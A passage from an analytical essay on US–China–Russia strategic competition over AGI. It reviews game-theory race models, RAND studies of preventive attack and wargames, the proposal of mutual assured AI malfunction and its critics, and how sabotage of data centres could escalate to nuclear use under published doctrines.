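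Other models leave more room for restraint. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries choosing between normal development and faster development with less attention to risk. Both are likely to accelerate when they expect the benefit of coming first to outweigh the dangers. When the perceived dangers are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins and Tan describes a race already under way. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that shared risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance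 (Part I)*, go further, arguing that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China.

A model's result depends heavily on the assumed fate of the loser. A government that believes coming second means subjugation will behave more like a player in Tan's model, even if that belief is mistaken.

### RAND's work on preventive attack

Burdette and Demelash try to identify when such beliefs could lead to war. The newsletter Import AI lists the four variables in their framework:

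1. the expected shift in the balance of power;
2. how well different kinds of preventive action would work;
3. what those actions would cost;
4. how far leaders see conflict with the rival, or excessive demands from it, as inevitable.

The pressure to attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to come fast and the first mover to keep its lead.

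In the opening case, the first variable favours war, because A expects to lose its deterrent. The second and third weigh strongly against it, because bombing B's data centres may not remove the model, and A would lose its cities if it attacked B's nuclear forces and the attack did not work almost perfectly. The third variable also helps to explain why governments have used force over a capability against Iraq and Iran but not against a nuclear-armed rival. The fourth depends on B's behaviour, and B has so far threatened nobody.

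Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that the probability of preventive war is low in absolute terms. They find that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, RAND's version of the paper, reports the same result.

If this result is right, B may be more dangerous than A, because B might attack to stop A from catching up. This reverses the usual picture, in which the frightened state strikes first. B would have better tools for an attack and perhaps less reason to fear retaliation. The nearest historical equivalent is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. The United States did not attack to keep it, but it had few bombs in those years and no confidence that they would win a war quickly. A state whose AI gave it that confidence would lack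 one of the main reasons for American restraint.

RAND has also run games in which players advise an American president during an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one scenario. Players first learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claimed to have already reached AGI and asked for government support.

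Players who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures. Players' views on this advantage also affected how seriously they took options that could help American AI but make relations with China less stable in a crisis. Those who worried more about the technology's safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

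Players in an exercise do not bear the consequences, and six runs are too few to show how often a real government would react this way. The result about procedures is still worrying, because doctrine restrains leaders partly by giving planners, lawyers and allies a chance to object, and a hurried government would leave them out. The players also had to judge technical claims they could not check, as A would have to judge reports about B's system.

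### Deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose turning any temptation a declining state may have to attack into a stable threat, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project. They could start by secretly corrupting a training run and, if that failed, move on to cyberattacks and eventually to physical attacks on data centres. The threat is meant to deter any state from making such a bid.

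The proposal's main advantage for A is an option between doing nothing and using nuclear weapons. If A can delay B's project by a year, it has time to hide its launchers better. The proposal also targets B early, when B has a laboratory result but no military option and sabotage might still work. Delaney expects China to have time to notice and respond if AI improves over months or years, though an unexpected algorithmic breakthrough could catch it unprepared.

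The idea of attacking data centres has spread well beyond that proposal. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), whose headline called the suggestion crazy, reported in September that an American expert had proposed targeted military strikes on Chinese data centres to prevent a breakthrough in superintelligence.

Michael Mazarr of RAND makes the most detailed case against MAIM in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He doubts anybody would believe the threat, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Neither would have good enough intelligence to justify starting a war, especially without an obvious threshold in AI development. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival acted could block the attack, which gives both sides a reason to hurry.

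Mazarr's deepest objection is that MAIM rests on a misunderstanding of the Cold War. He argues that peace then depended on each side's secure ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, whereas MAIM would keep both sides permanently ready to attack first over evidence they could easily misread. He and two colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

This objection is persuasive for large physical attacks but weaker for covert sabotage, which states already use against each other without starting wars. The most famous case is Stuxnet, malware that wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010 and is widely attributed to the United States and Israel. But a threat of minor sabotage may not deter a country that believes it is about to win a race of historic importance. Threatening greater damage makes the proposal a stronger deterrent but also more dangerous.

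Mazarr also questions whether a single moment of danger will arrive. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, advancing quickly in some fields and slowly in others. So far, he writes, neither Washington nor Beijing seems to expect sudden defeat. He proposes instead that both governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects, improve their intelligence gathering, keep up in the technology, and above all make their societies and AI systems harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) have a similar aim in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop counters to rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that the country can survive the transition to AGI whoever is ahead.

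Resilience has a drawback, because if B hides and hardens its data centres, A loses the option of limited sabotage and is left with worse options. It is more clearly stabilising for A to protect its nuclear forces than for B to protect its computers.

Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*, recommend keeping the vulnerability, but by agreement. In their scenario, humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes AI research public and intentionally enters a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction". An agreement would remove some of the ambiguity that troubles Mazarr, because the parties could settle in advance what counts as breaking it. It would not help A if B refused to join.

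### How sabotage could end in nuclear use

An attack by A on B's data centres might meet B's threshold, even if B's breakthrough did not meet A's.

If B is Russia and A fires a few conventional ballistic missiles at a Russian data centre, the launch alone could meet condition 19(a) of the Russian doctrine, which does not specify nuclear warheads. If A uses a large number of cruise missiles or drones instead, 19(e) could apply when they cross the border. If the data centre also houses computers that Russia needs for nuclear command, damaging it could meet 19(c), whether or not A knew they were there.

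If B is the United States, A's attack might count as a significant attack on infrastructure, one of the Pentagon's examples from 2018. An attack on a single empty building probably would not qualify, but a campaign against hundreds of sites and the power stations that supply them might well. If B is China or India, its promise would still rule out a nuclear reply.

B would then probably retaliate against the bases that launched the attack, using conventional weapons at first. If those bases also hold nuclear-capable aircraft or missiles, A's leaders could reasonably describe B's reply as an attack on their nuclear forces. B's AI makes this much more dangerous, because A already believes that B can find the rest of those forces. Two or three exchanges after a strike on a data center, both governments might be able to cite an attack clause as written.

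A secret operation that spoils a training run carries less of this risk. No missile appears on radar, nothing crosses a border, and B may take months to learn what went wrong or who did it. But B can restore a backup and start again. A would then have to decide whether to repeat the operation, accept the breakthrough, or attack openly.
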